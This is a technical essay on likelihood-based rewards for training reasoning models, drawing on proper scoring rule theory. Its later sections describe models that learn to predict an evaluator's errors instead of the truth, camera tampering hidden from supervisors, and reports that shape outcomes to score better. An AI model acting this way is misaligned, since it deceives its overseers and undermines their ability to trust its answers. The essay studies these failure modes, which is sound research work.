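# Incentive properties of likelihood-based rewards for training reasoning models

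## Background: rewards for reasoning models and proper scoring rules

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a reward function scores each attempt, and a weight update makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. In mathematics and programming, software can compute the score by checking the final answer. Many other tasks have no such checker, but their training data contain a known good answer. A likelihood reward measures the probability that a model assigns to that answer given the reasoning.

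A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an observed result into a payment. Statisticians, meteorologists and economists have studied such rules since 1950, mostly to find ways of paying forecasters that make honesty their best strategy. Likelihood rewards raise the same problem for a model in training, and much of the older theory applies to them, under conditions that need to be checked case by case.

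### The training loop

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt et al., 2026) describes the usual training setup. The model being trained, called the policy, defines a probability distribution $\pi_\theta$ over texts. Given a prompt $x$, it samples a reasoning trace $z$ one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and then an answer $a$. It then receives a reward $r$, and training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to raise the average reward over all prompts. Reinforcement learning is used because ordinary training data seldom contain reasoning traces. A textbook, for example, prints the problem and the solution but omits most of the thinking in between, so the model has to produce its own traces and learn from the resulting rewards.

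For each prompt the policy makes a group of $G$ attempts. The update then follows an estimate of the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights raises the expected reward fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta J \;\approx\; \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\,(r_i-b_i)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z_i,a_i\mid x)$$

The last factor is the change of weights that would make attempt $i$ more probable. The factor in front of it, the advantage, gives the size and sign of the push. It compares the attempt's reward $r_i$ with a baseline $b_i$, so that attempts above the baseline become more likely and attempts below it less likely. Subtracting a baseline does no harm on average, provided that it does not depend on attempt $i$ itself. Probabilities sum to one, so the last factor averages to zero over the policy's own samples, and a constant multiplied by it averages to zero as well. What the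 baseline does remove is noise. (When the model in training also computes the reward, the reward changes with $\theta$ and the gradient gains a further term.)

Two baselines are common. RLOO, the "leave-one-out" method that Kwiatkowski and colleagues used for nearly all their runs, uses the mean reward of the other $G-1$ attempts. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the group mean is attractive because it avoids training a second network to supply the baseline, as the older method PPO commonly does with a network about the size of the policy. GRPO also clips large updates and penalises drift from a fixed reference model.

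Suppose that one attempt in a group of four earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. Under RLOO, the successful attempt has an advantage of $1-0=1$ and each failure has $0-\tfrac13=-\tfrac13$. Under GRPO, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantages are about 1.7 and −0.6. Within a single prompt, the two methods' advantages are always proportional, and dividing by the standard deviation only changes how much one prompt counts against another. Both updates depend only on reward differences among attempts at the same prompt, so adding 10 to every reward in the group changes neither.

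### Where the verifier runs out

The simplest reward is the binary reward, which is 1 if a verifier marks the answer correct and 0 otherwise. In mathematics, the verifier can compare the final answer with the reference answer $a^*$ from the training data, and in programming, it can run the code against tests. For a given prompt, the expected binary reward is the policy's success probability.

*GeneralThinker* (2026) describes binary rewards as sparse, which is a weakness even where a verifier exists. If the policy solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a group of eight attempts contains no success 92% of the time. All eight rewards are then equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The average update is also small for hard prompts, which follows from an identity in *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning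 RL* (2026). The gradient of the logarithm of the success probability equals the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over correct attempts. Multiplying both sides by the success probability gives the gradient of the expected binary reward, so a prompt that the policy solves once in ten thousand attempts contributes with a weight of one in ten thousand.

No dependable verifier exists for essays or for long proofs in ordinary prose. Yang and colleagues point out that creative writing and open-ended questions may admit several valid outcomes whose quality depends on context and preference. Proofs are hard to verify because the problem usually states the conclusion already, so the merit of a proof lies in its steps, which a string comparison cannot assess. (Software can check proofs written in a formal language.) If the reward required an exact match with a long reference text, a model would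 almost never earn it. A model that gave every token of a 200-token reference answer a probability of 0.8, which is a very good prediction, would reproduce the whole text only about four times in $10^{20}$ attempts. Developers can train a second model to grade the answers, or ask a language model to judge them, but the resulting scores are proxies, and a policy may learn to exploit them during training.

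A reference answer is often available in these cases all the same, and a likelihood reward needs nothing else. *GeneralThinker* shows the mechanics on problems whose answers appear in a marked box. The procedure takes a sampled response, keeps the reasoning before the box, puts the reference answer where the model's own answer stood, and feeds the altered text back through the model. The model's output at each position includes the probability of the next token, and the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities over the reference answer is

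$$\log \pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z)=\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(a^*_t\mid x,z,a^*_{<t}).$$

One forward pass through the network computes the whole sum, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that the policy does not need to sample an answer. The reward is also graded, so two traces that would both have led to wrong answers can receive different scores. Other likelihood rewards use the probability without the logarithm, or an average over tokens, which changes the incentives.

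### Eliciting a belief

In information elicitation, a principal wants to learn an agent's private belief about an uncertain outcome. Wu (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, describes four steps: the principal announces a scoring rule, the agent makes a report, the outcome occurs, and the agent receives a score that depends on the report and the outcome. The principal never sees the belief, so the rule has to give the agent an incentive to report it truthfully.

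Let the outcome be one of $m$ possibilities. The agent believes that they have probabilities $q=(q_1,\dots,q_m)$ and reports probabilities $p$, which may or may not equal $q$. If possibility $i$ occurs, the agent receives $S(p,i)$. From the agent's point of view the expected score is $S(p,q)=\sum_i q_i\,S(p,i)$. The rule is proper if

$$S(q,q)\;\ge\; S(p,q)\quad\text{for all } p \text{ and } q,$$

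and strictly proper if equality holds only when $p=q$. Under a proper rule the truth is a best report; under a strictly proper rule it is the only one. The gap between the two is wide in practice. Consider a rule that gives 1 when the possibility with the highest reported probability occurs and 0 when it does not. An agent who thinks rain 70% likely earns 0.7 on average by reporting 70%, and earns exactly the same by reporting 51% or 99%. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, list this zero-one score as proper but not strictly proper. It extracts the agent's best guess and no usable information about confidence.

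Two strictly proper rules matter most for language models. The log score is $S(p,i)=\log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the agent gave to the outcome that occurred. The Brier score is based on squared error. For a yes-or-no event, it is the loss $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the reported probability of "yes" and $y$ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced it in 1950. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, he wanted a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". Some writers give better forecasts higher scores, and others give them lower scores. Here scores are rewards to be maximized, except where the word "loss" appears.

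Take an agent who believes that an event has probability 0.7. Reporting 0.7 costs an expected Brier loss of

$$0.7\times(1-0.7)^2+0.3\times 0.7^2=0.063+0.147=0.21.$$

Reporting 1 costs nothing if the event occurs and a full point if it does not, for an expected loss of 0.30. Boldness is therefore a losing strategy, although it would look better on seven occasions out of ten. For a general report $p$ the expected loss works out as $0.21+(p-0.7)^2$. The first part is the price of real uncertainty, which no report can avoid. The second is the price of misreporting, and it vanishes only at 0.7. (Gneiting and Raftery sum the squared gap over both outcomes, which doubles these figures and alters no incentive.)

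The log score has the same best report as the Brier score but penalizes departures from it differently. Frongillo and Waggoner, in *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation*, prove that the log score is proper by showing that the expected score lost by reporting $p$ under belief $q$ is $\sum_i q_i\log(q_i/p_i)$. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when $p=q$. For the agent with belief 0.7, reports of 0.5 and 0.9 are equally bad under the Brier score, and each loses 0.04 in expectation. Under the log score, with natural logarithms, the report of 0.5 loses 0.08 and the overconfident report of 0.9 loses 0.15. A report of 1 has an expected score of minus infinity. Properness determines which report is best but not how the others rank. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited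 data. A model in training is nearly always an imperfect forecaster, so two rewards with the same optimum may still steer it along different paths.

The guarantee also assumes that the report does not affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) gives the example of an AI that forecasts a bank run for a newspaper, whose readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. In such cases, the report with the highest expected score is generally not accurate under any strictly proper rule. This problem does not arise when the model predicts a reference answer, which was fixed before the model wrote anything. It can arise when the model reports confidence in its own answer, because the model chooses both the answer and the confidence.

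A principal who can never observe the outcome cannot use a proper scoring rule directly. Peer prediction methods address this case by comparing several agents' reports with one another.

### One convex function behind every proper rule

The log and Brier scores look unrelated, yet a single recipe produces both, together with every other proper rule that meets a mild regularity condition. John McCarthy stated it in 1956 and Leonard Savage developed it in 1971; Gneiting and Raftery supplied a rigorous version and extended it well beyond finite sets of outcomes. Choose a convex function $G$ of the probabilities, which is to say a bowl-shaped one. The score is

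$$S(p,i)=G(p)+G'_i(p)-\sum_{j}p_j\,G'_j(p),$$

where $G'(p)$ is the slope of $G$ at $p$ (or a subgradient, if $G$ has a kink there). A rule of this form is proper, every regular proper rule has this form, and strict properness corresponds to strict convexity, meaning a bowl with no flat stretches.

To see why this works for a yes-or-no event, draw $G$ as a curve over the interval from 0 to 1. The principal draws the tangent to the curve at the agent's report. The agent receives the tangent's height at 1 if the event occurs and its height at 0 if it doesn't, so an agent with belief $q$ expects to receive the tangent's height at $q$. Because $G$ is convex, the tangent never rises above the curve, and it touches the curve at $q$ if the agent reports $q$. Honest reporting therefore earns $G(q)$ on average, and any other report earns less by the vertical gap between the curve and the tangent at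 $q$. This gap is called the Bregman divergence. For the log score it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence met above, and for the Brier score it is a squared distance.

The curve $G(p)=p^2-p$ generates the binary Brier score, with the sign reversed to make it a reward, and reproduces the earlier numbers. At $p=0.7$ the curve's height is −0.21, the expected score of the honest agent. The tangent at $p=1$ has slope 1 and height 0, so at $p=0.7$ its height is −0.30, the agent's expected score if it claims certainty.

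The same curve measures the value of more information. If an agent looks at evidence before reporting, its belief may move up or down, but the average of the possible new beliefs equals the old one. Because the curve is convex, its average height at the new beliefs is at least its height at the old one, so looking at the evidence never lowers an honest agent's expected score. As Frongillo and Waggoner note, a proper rule generally gives a higher expected score for better information, and a designer can choose the shape of $G$ to make acquiring it worth the effort. This matters for reasoning models, where the hope is that the reward will encourage useful work before the answer as well as an honest answer.

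### Why the log score suits text

Most proper scoring rules require the whole reported distribution. The Brier score for many outcomes, for example, contains the sum of the squares of all the reported probabilities, including those of outcomes that did not occur. This sum is easy to compute for a weather forecast with three categories. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) explains that it is infeasible for text, because a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a maximum length $T$ allow about $V^T$ possible texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a maximum length of 20, there are about $10^{94}$.

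The log score avoids the problem because it is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred. A language model can compute this probability efficiently as the product of its token probabilities. José Bernardo proved in 1979, under regularity conditions, that when there are at least three possible outcomes, every proper local rule has the form $A\log p_i+B(i)$, where $A$ is a constant and $B$ depends only on the outcome. With two outcomes, the probability of one determines the probability of the other, so the binary Brier score is also local. In training, all attempts at a prompt share one reference answer, so $B(a^*)$ is the same for the whole group and the baseline cancels it.

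Oesterheld and colleagues note that the log score is the negative of the cross-entropy loss used to pretrain language models to predict text. The score can also be interpreted in bits, an advantage that Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, finds the non-local rules lack. With base-2 logarithms, a forecast that scores one bit higher than another gave twice as much probability to what actually happened.

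Locality has drawbacks. The log score has no lower bound, so a single outcome to which the model gave almost no probability can dominate an average. It also gives no credit for near misses. Atmospheric scientists have long objected that a forecast of 19 degrees deserves partial credit when the temperature turns out to be 20, and the objection seems stronger for text, where a paraphrase of the reference answer counts as a different outcome. As an alternative to the log score, Shao and colleagues applied the Brier score to each next-token prediction separately, where the only possible outcomes are the tokens in the vocabulary. A model that gets every conditional probability right also gets the probability of the whole text right, so the score remains strictly proper. In their experiments on translation and summarisation, this change improved the generated text, including with models of 7 and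 13 billion parameters. However, they were fitting models to given texts and did not use the score to reward reasoning traces.

### Information, and what processing can do to it

The log score ties elicitation to information theory. The entropy $H(Y)$ of an outcome $Y$ is the expected log loss of an agent who knows the base rates and nothing else. If the agent also sees a signal $Z$ and uses it perfectly, the expected loss falls to $H(Y\mid Z)$. The difference is the mutual information,

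$$I(Y;Z)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid Z),$$

which is zero when signal and outcome are independent and positive otherwise. It is the gain from looking at evidence described above, with the log score's curve in the role of $G$.

The data-processing inequality limits this gain. If a report $W$ is produced from $Z$ alone, with no other access to $Y$, then $I(Y;W)\le I(Y;Z)$, so rewording, summarising or elaborating a report cannot add information about the outcome. For instance, if it rains on half of all days, an instrument that is right nine times in ten carries 0.53 bits of information about the rain, and a clerk who miscopies one reading in ten passes on only 0.32 bits. A clerk who can also look out of the window may well add information, as may a writer who has already seen the reference answer.

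The data-processing inequality does not make reasoning pointless, because it does not limit how much a trace can improve a particular model's prediction. A likelihood reward reflects that improvement. The policy writes its trace from the prompt, so for fixed weights the trace contains no information about the reference answer beyond what the prompt already holds. But mutual information describes an ideal reader with unlimited computing power. For example, a prompt that asks for the prime factors of a large number determines the answer completely, so an ideal reader would need no trace. A real model that has to answer at once may give the correct factors almost no probability, and then give them nearly all of it after reading a worked calculation.

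## Deciding what the reward should elicit

A designer who asks for "honest reasoning" may want any of three properties. The first is that the probabilities a model gives to possible answers match its evidence. The second is that the confidence it states in words or numbers is truthful, and the third is that its trace shows how it actually reached its answer. A model can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a model may give an answer a probability of 0.7 after reasoning, and be right in 70% of such cases. Its probabilities are then well calibrated, but its stated confidence is false if it writes "I am certain", and its trace is misleading if it presents a derivation when the answer came from a partly memorized solution.

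Rewards differ in which property they act on. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes RLCR, a method in which the model gives an answer and states its confidence as a number between 0 and 1, which a proper scoring rule then grades. A likelihood reward acts on the answer distribution and affects the trace only indirectly. Even rewards for correct answers do not guarantee a trace that a checker can follow to the answer, or one that the answer causally depends on, as *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) argues.

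A human forecaster can believe one probability and report another, but a likelihood reward is computed directly from the network's output probabilities, which training changes. For this kind of reward, an answer distribution is honest if it matches the frequencies of the reference answers, as far as the model can predict them from the prompt and the trace. Whether the network also holds information that its answers do not express is a separate question, which becomes important when the references are unreliable.

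### The distribution is the report and the trace is an action

In elicitation terms, the policy is the agent, the reference answer is the outcome, and the scored report is $\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,z)$, the model's whole distribution over answers after it has written its trace $z$. The score does not depend on which answer the model would then sample. The trace is like a forecaster's research, which is not scored itself but changes the forecast.

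The gradient of the expected log reward shows the same division. Following earlier work on the JEPO method, Kwiatkowski and colleagues write it, for a given prompt, as

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z)\big].$$

The term with $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)$ is the policy gradient applied to the trace. The remaining term is supervised learning on the reference answer, which improves the report after a given trace. Yang and colleagues note that a decomposition of this kind explains how a reference answer can shape a trace that no verifier checks.

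### What a trace earns

Fix a prompt $x$. Let $q(a)$ be the probability that the reference answer is $a$, and write $p_z(a)$ for $\pi_\theta(a\mid x,z)$. If the reference does not depend on the trace once the prompt is given, the expected log reward of a trace is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a^*\sim q}\big[\log p_z(a^*)\big]=\sum_a q(a)\log q(a)-\sum_a q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{p_z(a)}=-H(q)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_z).$$

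The first equality follows from adding and subtracting $\sum_a q(a)\log q(a)$. The entropy $H(q)$ is the same for every attempt at the prompt, so the baseline removes it on average. The attempts therefore differ in expected reward only through the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the answer distribution after the trace is from the distribution of references.

Suppose 70% of the reference answers to a question are A and 30% are B. The entropy of this distribution is 0.61 nats, so the average log-likelihood reward for a trace cannot exceed −0.61. A trace reaches this maximum if the model then assigns probability 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B. The average reward is −0.69 if the model assigns 0.5 to each, and −0.93 if it assigns 0.95 to A and 0.05 to B.

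The derivation assumes that the reference is independent of the trace given the prompt. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* when they compare a candidate text with a reference. The assumption holds in the usual setup, where someone wrote the answer in advance and the policy sees only the prompt, but it fails when the trace's writer can see the answer. Yang and colleagues report that the P2S method, for example, generates candidate reasoning chains from the question and the answer together, filters them, and keeps the one that gives the reference the highest likelihood. Such a chain could copy the answer, and its reward would then approach zero, above the ceiling of $-H(q)$, even though nothing in it would help to predict the reference on a new prompt.

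Two traces that lead to the same answer distribution earn the same reward for every reference. This holds for any reward that depends only on the answer distribution and the reference, whether or not it is proper. A careful proof, a proof with two errors that cancel, and a page of irrelevant text all earn the same reward if they lead to the same answer probabilities. Properness applies to the reported distribution, not to the text of the trace. When rewards tie, the policy's existing tendencies will likely determine which kind of trace it writes, because training can reinforce only what the policy samples.

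*RLPR* (2025), which rewards the average probability of the reference tokens, treats the probability of the correct answer as the model's "internal evaluation of the reasoning quality". Its evidence is that the reward tracks the quality of the answers the model generates, which doesn't establish that it measures the quality of the reasoning. *GeneralThinker* claims, more defensibly, that the likelihood measures how well a piece of reasoning supports the reference answer under the current policy. The claim is limited to the current policy because a different one might reach another answer from the same reasoning.

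A designer also has to decide whether the report is the distribution after one trace or the distribution over many attempts. Kwiatkowski and colleagues distinguish the two, defining the overall answer probability as the average of $\pi_\theta(a\mid x,z)$ over traces. Suppose the policy in the example above ends its trace with 0.99 for A on 70% of attempts and 0.99 for B on the rest. Over many attempts, the distribution of its answers closely matches that of the references, but its average reward is −1.94, far below −0.61, because each single report is badly overconfident. The log reward thus favours calibration after every trace, which is what a user who reads only one trace needs. If calibration across attempts is enough, the designer can use JEPO's reward, which is the logarithm of the average probability over a group of traces.

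### Conditions for the guarantee

For the theory of proper scoring rules to say anything about a trained model's answer distribution, five conditions have to hold.

- The function of the likelihood is strictly proper. The log score is; the linear score is not.
- The report is a normalised distribution, so that more probability for one answer means less for the others. Otherwise a report could give a high value to every answer at once.
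- The references follow the distribution that the designer cares about.
- The model cannot influence which reference it will face.
- Training brings the model near the optimum, on new prompts as well as on the training set.

A reward that multiplies the token probabilities over the complete answer, including the marker that ends it, is normalised automatically, because a language model's token probabilities then define a distribution over whole texts. It is harder to establish that the model is near the optimum. Most datasets contain a single reference answer per prompt, so a model that sees the same pairs many times does best on them by giving each recorded answer a probability of 1, however uncertain the question. The reference answers reflect the distribution $q$ only across fresh prompts that the model cannot tell apart.

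A model can be calibrated without reaching the global optimum of the loss. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) proves, for yes-or-no predictions, that a predictor is close to calibrated exactly when no simple, smooth adjustment of its outputs would noticeably lower the loss on test data. If a model says 0.9 in cases where it is right 70% of the time, replacing 0.9 with 0.7 would cut its expected Brier loss from 0.25 to 0.21, so the model has not reached even this local optimum. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends the link between near-optimal loss and near-calibration to more than two outcomes. But calibrated predictions can be uninformative, since a forecaster who always announces the base rate is perfectly calibrated.

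A model trained with a strictly proper reward can still be far from the optimum after a realistic amount of training. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B to forecast news events, using 7,076 questions, 200 training steps and one of five strictly proper rules as the reward. The model wrote its probability as text, so the study concerns stated forecasts rather than answer likelihoods, but an ideal learner would have reached the same optimum under all five rules. On 965 new questions, the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency was 0.110 for the untrained model, 0.043 after training with the log score, and 0.095 after training with a rule that concentrates its weight on forecasts near 0.5. That rule probably did poorly because only 28.5% of the test events occurred, so many forecasts belonged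 in a region where it is nearly flat. The comparison rests on one training run per rule, and the length of the models' outputs varied about sevenfold, so the spread between the rules is more informative than their exact ranking.

### When references record what people believe

The formula above depends on the distribution of reference answers, not on which answer is true. Suppose that four in five annotators share a misconception about some question and the rest answer correctly. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.98 and the misconception 0.02 earns an expected log reward of −3.13. A model that gives the misconception 0.8 and the right answer 0.2 earns −0.50, the highest value available. The scoring rule works correctly here, since it rewards an accurate prediction of what annotators write, but the designer wanted the model to predict the right answer.

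Mislabelled data would be manageable if people could always find the errors, but a model can sometimes infer facts that its supervisors cannot check. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named the problem of getting a model to report such facts "eliciting latent knowledge". LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* illustrates it with a model that predicts what security cameras will show. Some plans would tamper with the cameras so that the pictures look fine whatever happens in the room. The problem is to train the model to report this tampering, which it may represent internally.

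*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalises the problem and proves a theorem about it. The paper describes the training environment by a causal diagram, with nodes for facts about the world, the model's answer and the training reward. An answer is truthful if it states the true value of the variable it is about, and honest if it states the value that is most probable under the model's beliefs. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy, and repeats one of their mistakes, is honest but not truthful. The reward may depend only on what the developers can observe. A human or automatic evaluator makes its best guess about the truth and rewards answers that match that guess.

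If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the model can learn to predict, every fully capable model becomes what Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator, which answers as the evaluator would. This is the misconception example applied to single answers instead of distributions. Their main result is stronger because it holds even if the evaluator is perfect throughout training. A model might acquire the goal of saying what is true or the goal of saying what the evaluator will judge to be true. While the evaluator makes no mistakes, the same answers are best for both goals, so a model that competently pursues the second gets full reward, and a training procedure that looks only at behaviour has no basis for rejecting it. If the evaluator errs on cases outside the training distribution, this model will repeat those errors. In one of their examples, engineers label code snippets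 as correct or faulty, and every training label is right. The trained model may have learned to detect faults or to predict an engineer's label, and these would produce different labels only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

A likelihood reward can also fail to distinguish a model that predicts the truth from one that predicts what a reference writer would write. If every reference in the training set is correct, the two models can assign identical probabilities on every training prompt and so earn identical rewards.

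The theorem's central assumption is that, for all the developers know, the training strategy may produce any model that performs optimally in training. Real training algorithms favour some models over others, and one might favour truth-tellers. The theorem shows that a model's behaviour in training cannot guarantee that it is a truth-teller, but does not give the probability that it is a simulator. The framework also assumes that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables, that questions refer to these variables unambiguously and that the model makes no mistakes about what it observes. Relaxing these assumptions would probably make the problem harder, since it is unclear what an honest answer would be if the model had no concept corresponding to the question. The result about predictable mistakes has further technical restrictions. It covers almost all environments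 with a single decision and a single reward, in which the best policy changes with the circumstances and the answer affects nothing that the reward depends on.

Friedl and colleagues also identify cases where rewarding truth does produce honest answers. When the evaluator is accurate, a model maximises its expected reward by giving its best guess, even if that guess turns out to be wrong. If the model's observations are also sufficient to settle the question, then above some level of capability its best guesses are always correct, and the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones. Rewarding truth can still produce honest answers when the evaluator makes mistakes, provided the mistakes are noise that the model cannot predict. Under a likelihood reward, however, such noise distorts the probabilities the model should report, even though it leaves the best guess unchanged. If annotators make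 random errors on one question in five, the true answer is still the most likely reference, but the model maximises its expected reward by giving that answer a probability of 0.8 rather than the near-certainty its information might justify.

None of these cases extends by itself to questions that the evaluator gets wrong. Friedl and colleagues see a basic difference here from the older theory, in which a scoring rule pays an agent for each report and the agent already wants the payment. A deployed model receives no payment, so its honesty has to persist as a disposition acquired in training. One practical response is to turn hidden facts into observable ones. In the forecasting experiment, Turtel and colleagues used outcomes that became known after the forecast's information cutoff, so the labels came from later events rather than anyone's opinion of their likelihood. This works for questions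 whose answers will become known. Friedl and colleagues also suggest feedback based on the model's internal workings, which the theorem doesn't cover because such feedback uses more than behaviour.

### When the prediction changes the outcome

The model can influence a reference that annotators write after reading its draft, but not one fixed in advance. Oesterheld and colleagues model such influence, which the bank-run forecast also had, by treating the true probability as a function $f(p)$ of the report $p$. An honest report is then a fixed point, where $f(p)=p$, so it is still accurate after everyone has reacted to it. However, the agent maximises the expected score of $p$ under $f(p)$, and it can raise this score either by predicting better or by making the outcome easier to predict.

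Suppose that an event has probability $f(p)=0.3+0.5p$ when the model announces $p$. The only honest report is 0.6, which has an expected Brier loss of $0.6\times0.4^2+0.4\times0.6^2=0.24$. The expected loss for a general report is $0.3-0.1p$, so the best report is 1. That report raises the event's probability to 0.8 and has an expected loss of only 0.20, even though its claim of certainty is wrong one time in five. The log score penalizes false certainty too heavily for 1 to be the best report, but it still favors a dishonest report over the honest one. A report of 0.82 gives the event a probability of only 0.71, yet its expected score is −0.638, compared with −0.673 for a report of 0.6.

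Changing the scoring rule does not help in general. For every strictly proper rule and every honest report strictly between the extremes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a reaction under which some other report scores higher. The argument starts from a world where every prediction is self-fulfilling. All reports are then accurate, so the agent picks one with a high value on the convex curve that generates the rule, typically a confident one. Slightly weakening the prediction's influence leaves only one honest report but barely changes the scores, so the agent still prefers the confident report. Even for a smooth reaction drawn at random, under mild conditions, the probability that an optimal report short of the extremes is also honest is zero. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 random linear reactions, the optimal report under the Brier score was on average 0.10 away from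 the true distribution.

For yes-or-no events, a designer who knows a limit on the model's influence can choose a proper rule that makes the error as small as desired. But the reward is then very uneven, because the same misreport loses exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. A model trained on this reward might predict poorly at probabilities where a misreport loses little. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error.

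A better remedy is to change what training optimises. Under suitable conditions, training settles on honest reports if it treats the outcome distribution as fixed while improving the report, and only then observes how the world reacts. The supervised term in the gradient above works this way because it takes the reference as given, but the term that reinforces traces does not. If a trace or draft can influence the reference, attempts that made the reference more predictable will score higher, so training will reinforce them along with attempts that predicted well. Turtel and colleagues avoided this problem by training on events that had already resolved, which no forecast could affect.

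## Choosing the function of the likelihood

The designer of a likelihood reward must choose which function of $p=\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z)$ to use. VeriFree, the method in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2026), uses the probability itself. Other rewards take the logarithm, or average either quantity over the tokens of the answer. JEPO, the method in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang et al., 2025), averages $p$ over several traces and then takes the logarithm. The benchmark *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text* (2026) clips each token's log-probability from below at −2.

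All these rewards are highest when the reference has probability 1, so the choice of function would hardly affect the optimum if the model could always work out the reference. The choice matters more when the model is uncertain, which is common even in mathematics, where each problem has one right answer but a model may not reliably find it.

The table gives the best report for a model that believes the one-token reference answer is A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. The entries in the last column are derived from the formulas, not from experiments.

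| Reward | Formula | Best report (A / B) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability (VeriFree) | $\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z)$ | 1 / 0 |
| Average probability | $\frac{1}{\lvert a^*\rvert}\sum_t\pi_\theta(a^*_t\mid x,z,a^*_{<t})$ | 1 / 0 |
| Log-probability | $\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z)$ | 0.7 / 0.3 |
| Average log-probability | $\frac{1}{\lvert a^*\rvert}\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z)$ | 0.7 / 0.3 |
| Multi-sample log (JEPO) | $\log\frac1G\sum_{i}\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z_i)$ | 0.7 / 0.3, averaged over the traces |
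| Clipped average log-probability | $\frac{1}{\lvert a^*\rvert}\sum_t\max\{\log\pi_\theta(a^*_t\mid x,z,a^*_{<t}),\,-2\}$ | 1 / 0 |

### Honesty or certainty

The probability without a logarithm is the linear score. If the model reports $p$ for A, its expected reward is

$$0.7p+0.3(1-p)=0.3+0.4p,$$

which rises all the way to $p=1$. Honesty earns 0.58 and certainty earns 0.70. Under the log score, as before, honesty earns −0.611 and certainty earns minus infinity.

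The result for the linear score is a special case of a theorem in *Beyond MLE* (Shao, Ma and colleagues, 2023). If the reward is any increasing convex function of the probability, such as its square, and no two answers are equally likely, the optimal report puts all the probability on the most likely answer. The logarithm is concave, so each further increase in the probability of A adds less reward than the one before, and at some point leaving the rest of the probability on B gives a higher expected reward than moving it to A.

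A reward that curves downwards can still favour dishonest reports. For the reward $p^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, setting the derivatives equal shows that the best report is proportional to $q^{1/(1-\alpha)}$, where $q$ is the belief. With $\alpha=\tfrac12$, the square root of the probability, a belief of 0.7 gives a best report of 0.84. The best report approaches the belief as $\alpha$ falls towards 0 and approaches certainty as $\alpha$ rises towards 1. Other rewards favour reports that are less confident than the belief. The NOVER method uses perplexity to rank attempts, and for one-token answers the perplexity is $1/p$. If the reward is minus the perplexity, the best report for a belief of 0.7 is 0.60.

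Whether overconfidence is a defect depends on the use. The 2023 paper by Shao and colleagues presents it as an advantage for translation, where a user wants one good sentence and doesn't need the probabilities of the alternatives. A designer can accept the linear score if they only want the likeliest answer, but not if they want to use the answer distribution to measure confidence.

### VeriFree and the binary reward

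VeriFree has the same expected reward as ordinary training with an exact-match verifier. Suppose the model has written a trace $z$ and now samples an answer $a$, which earns 1 if it equals the reference and 0 otherwise. The expected reward of the trace is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,z)}\big[\mathbf 1\{a=a^*\}\big]=\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid x,z)\,\mathbf 1\{a=a^*\}=\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z).$$

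VeriFree uses this expectation directly as the reward instead of sampling an answer to estimate it. The equality also means that binary rewards create the same incentive as the linear score. With an exact-match verifier, the average reward is 0.58 for sampling A and B in honest proportions and 0.70 for always answering A.

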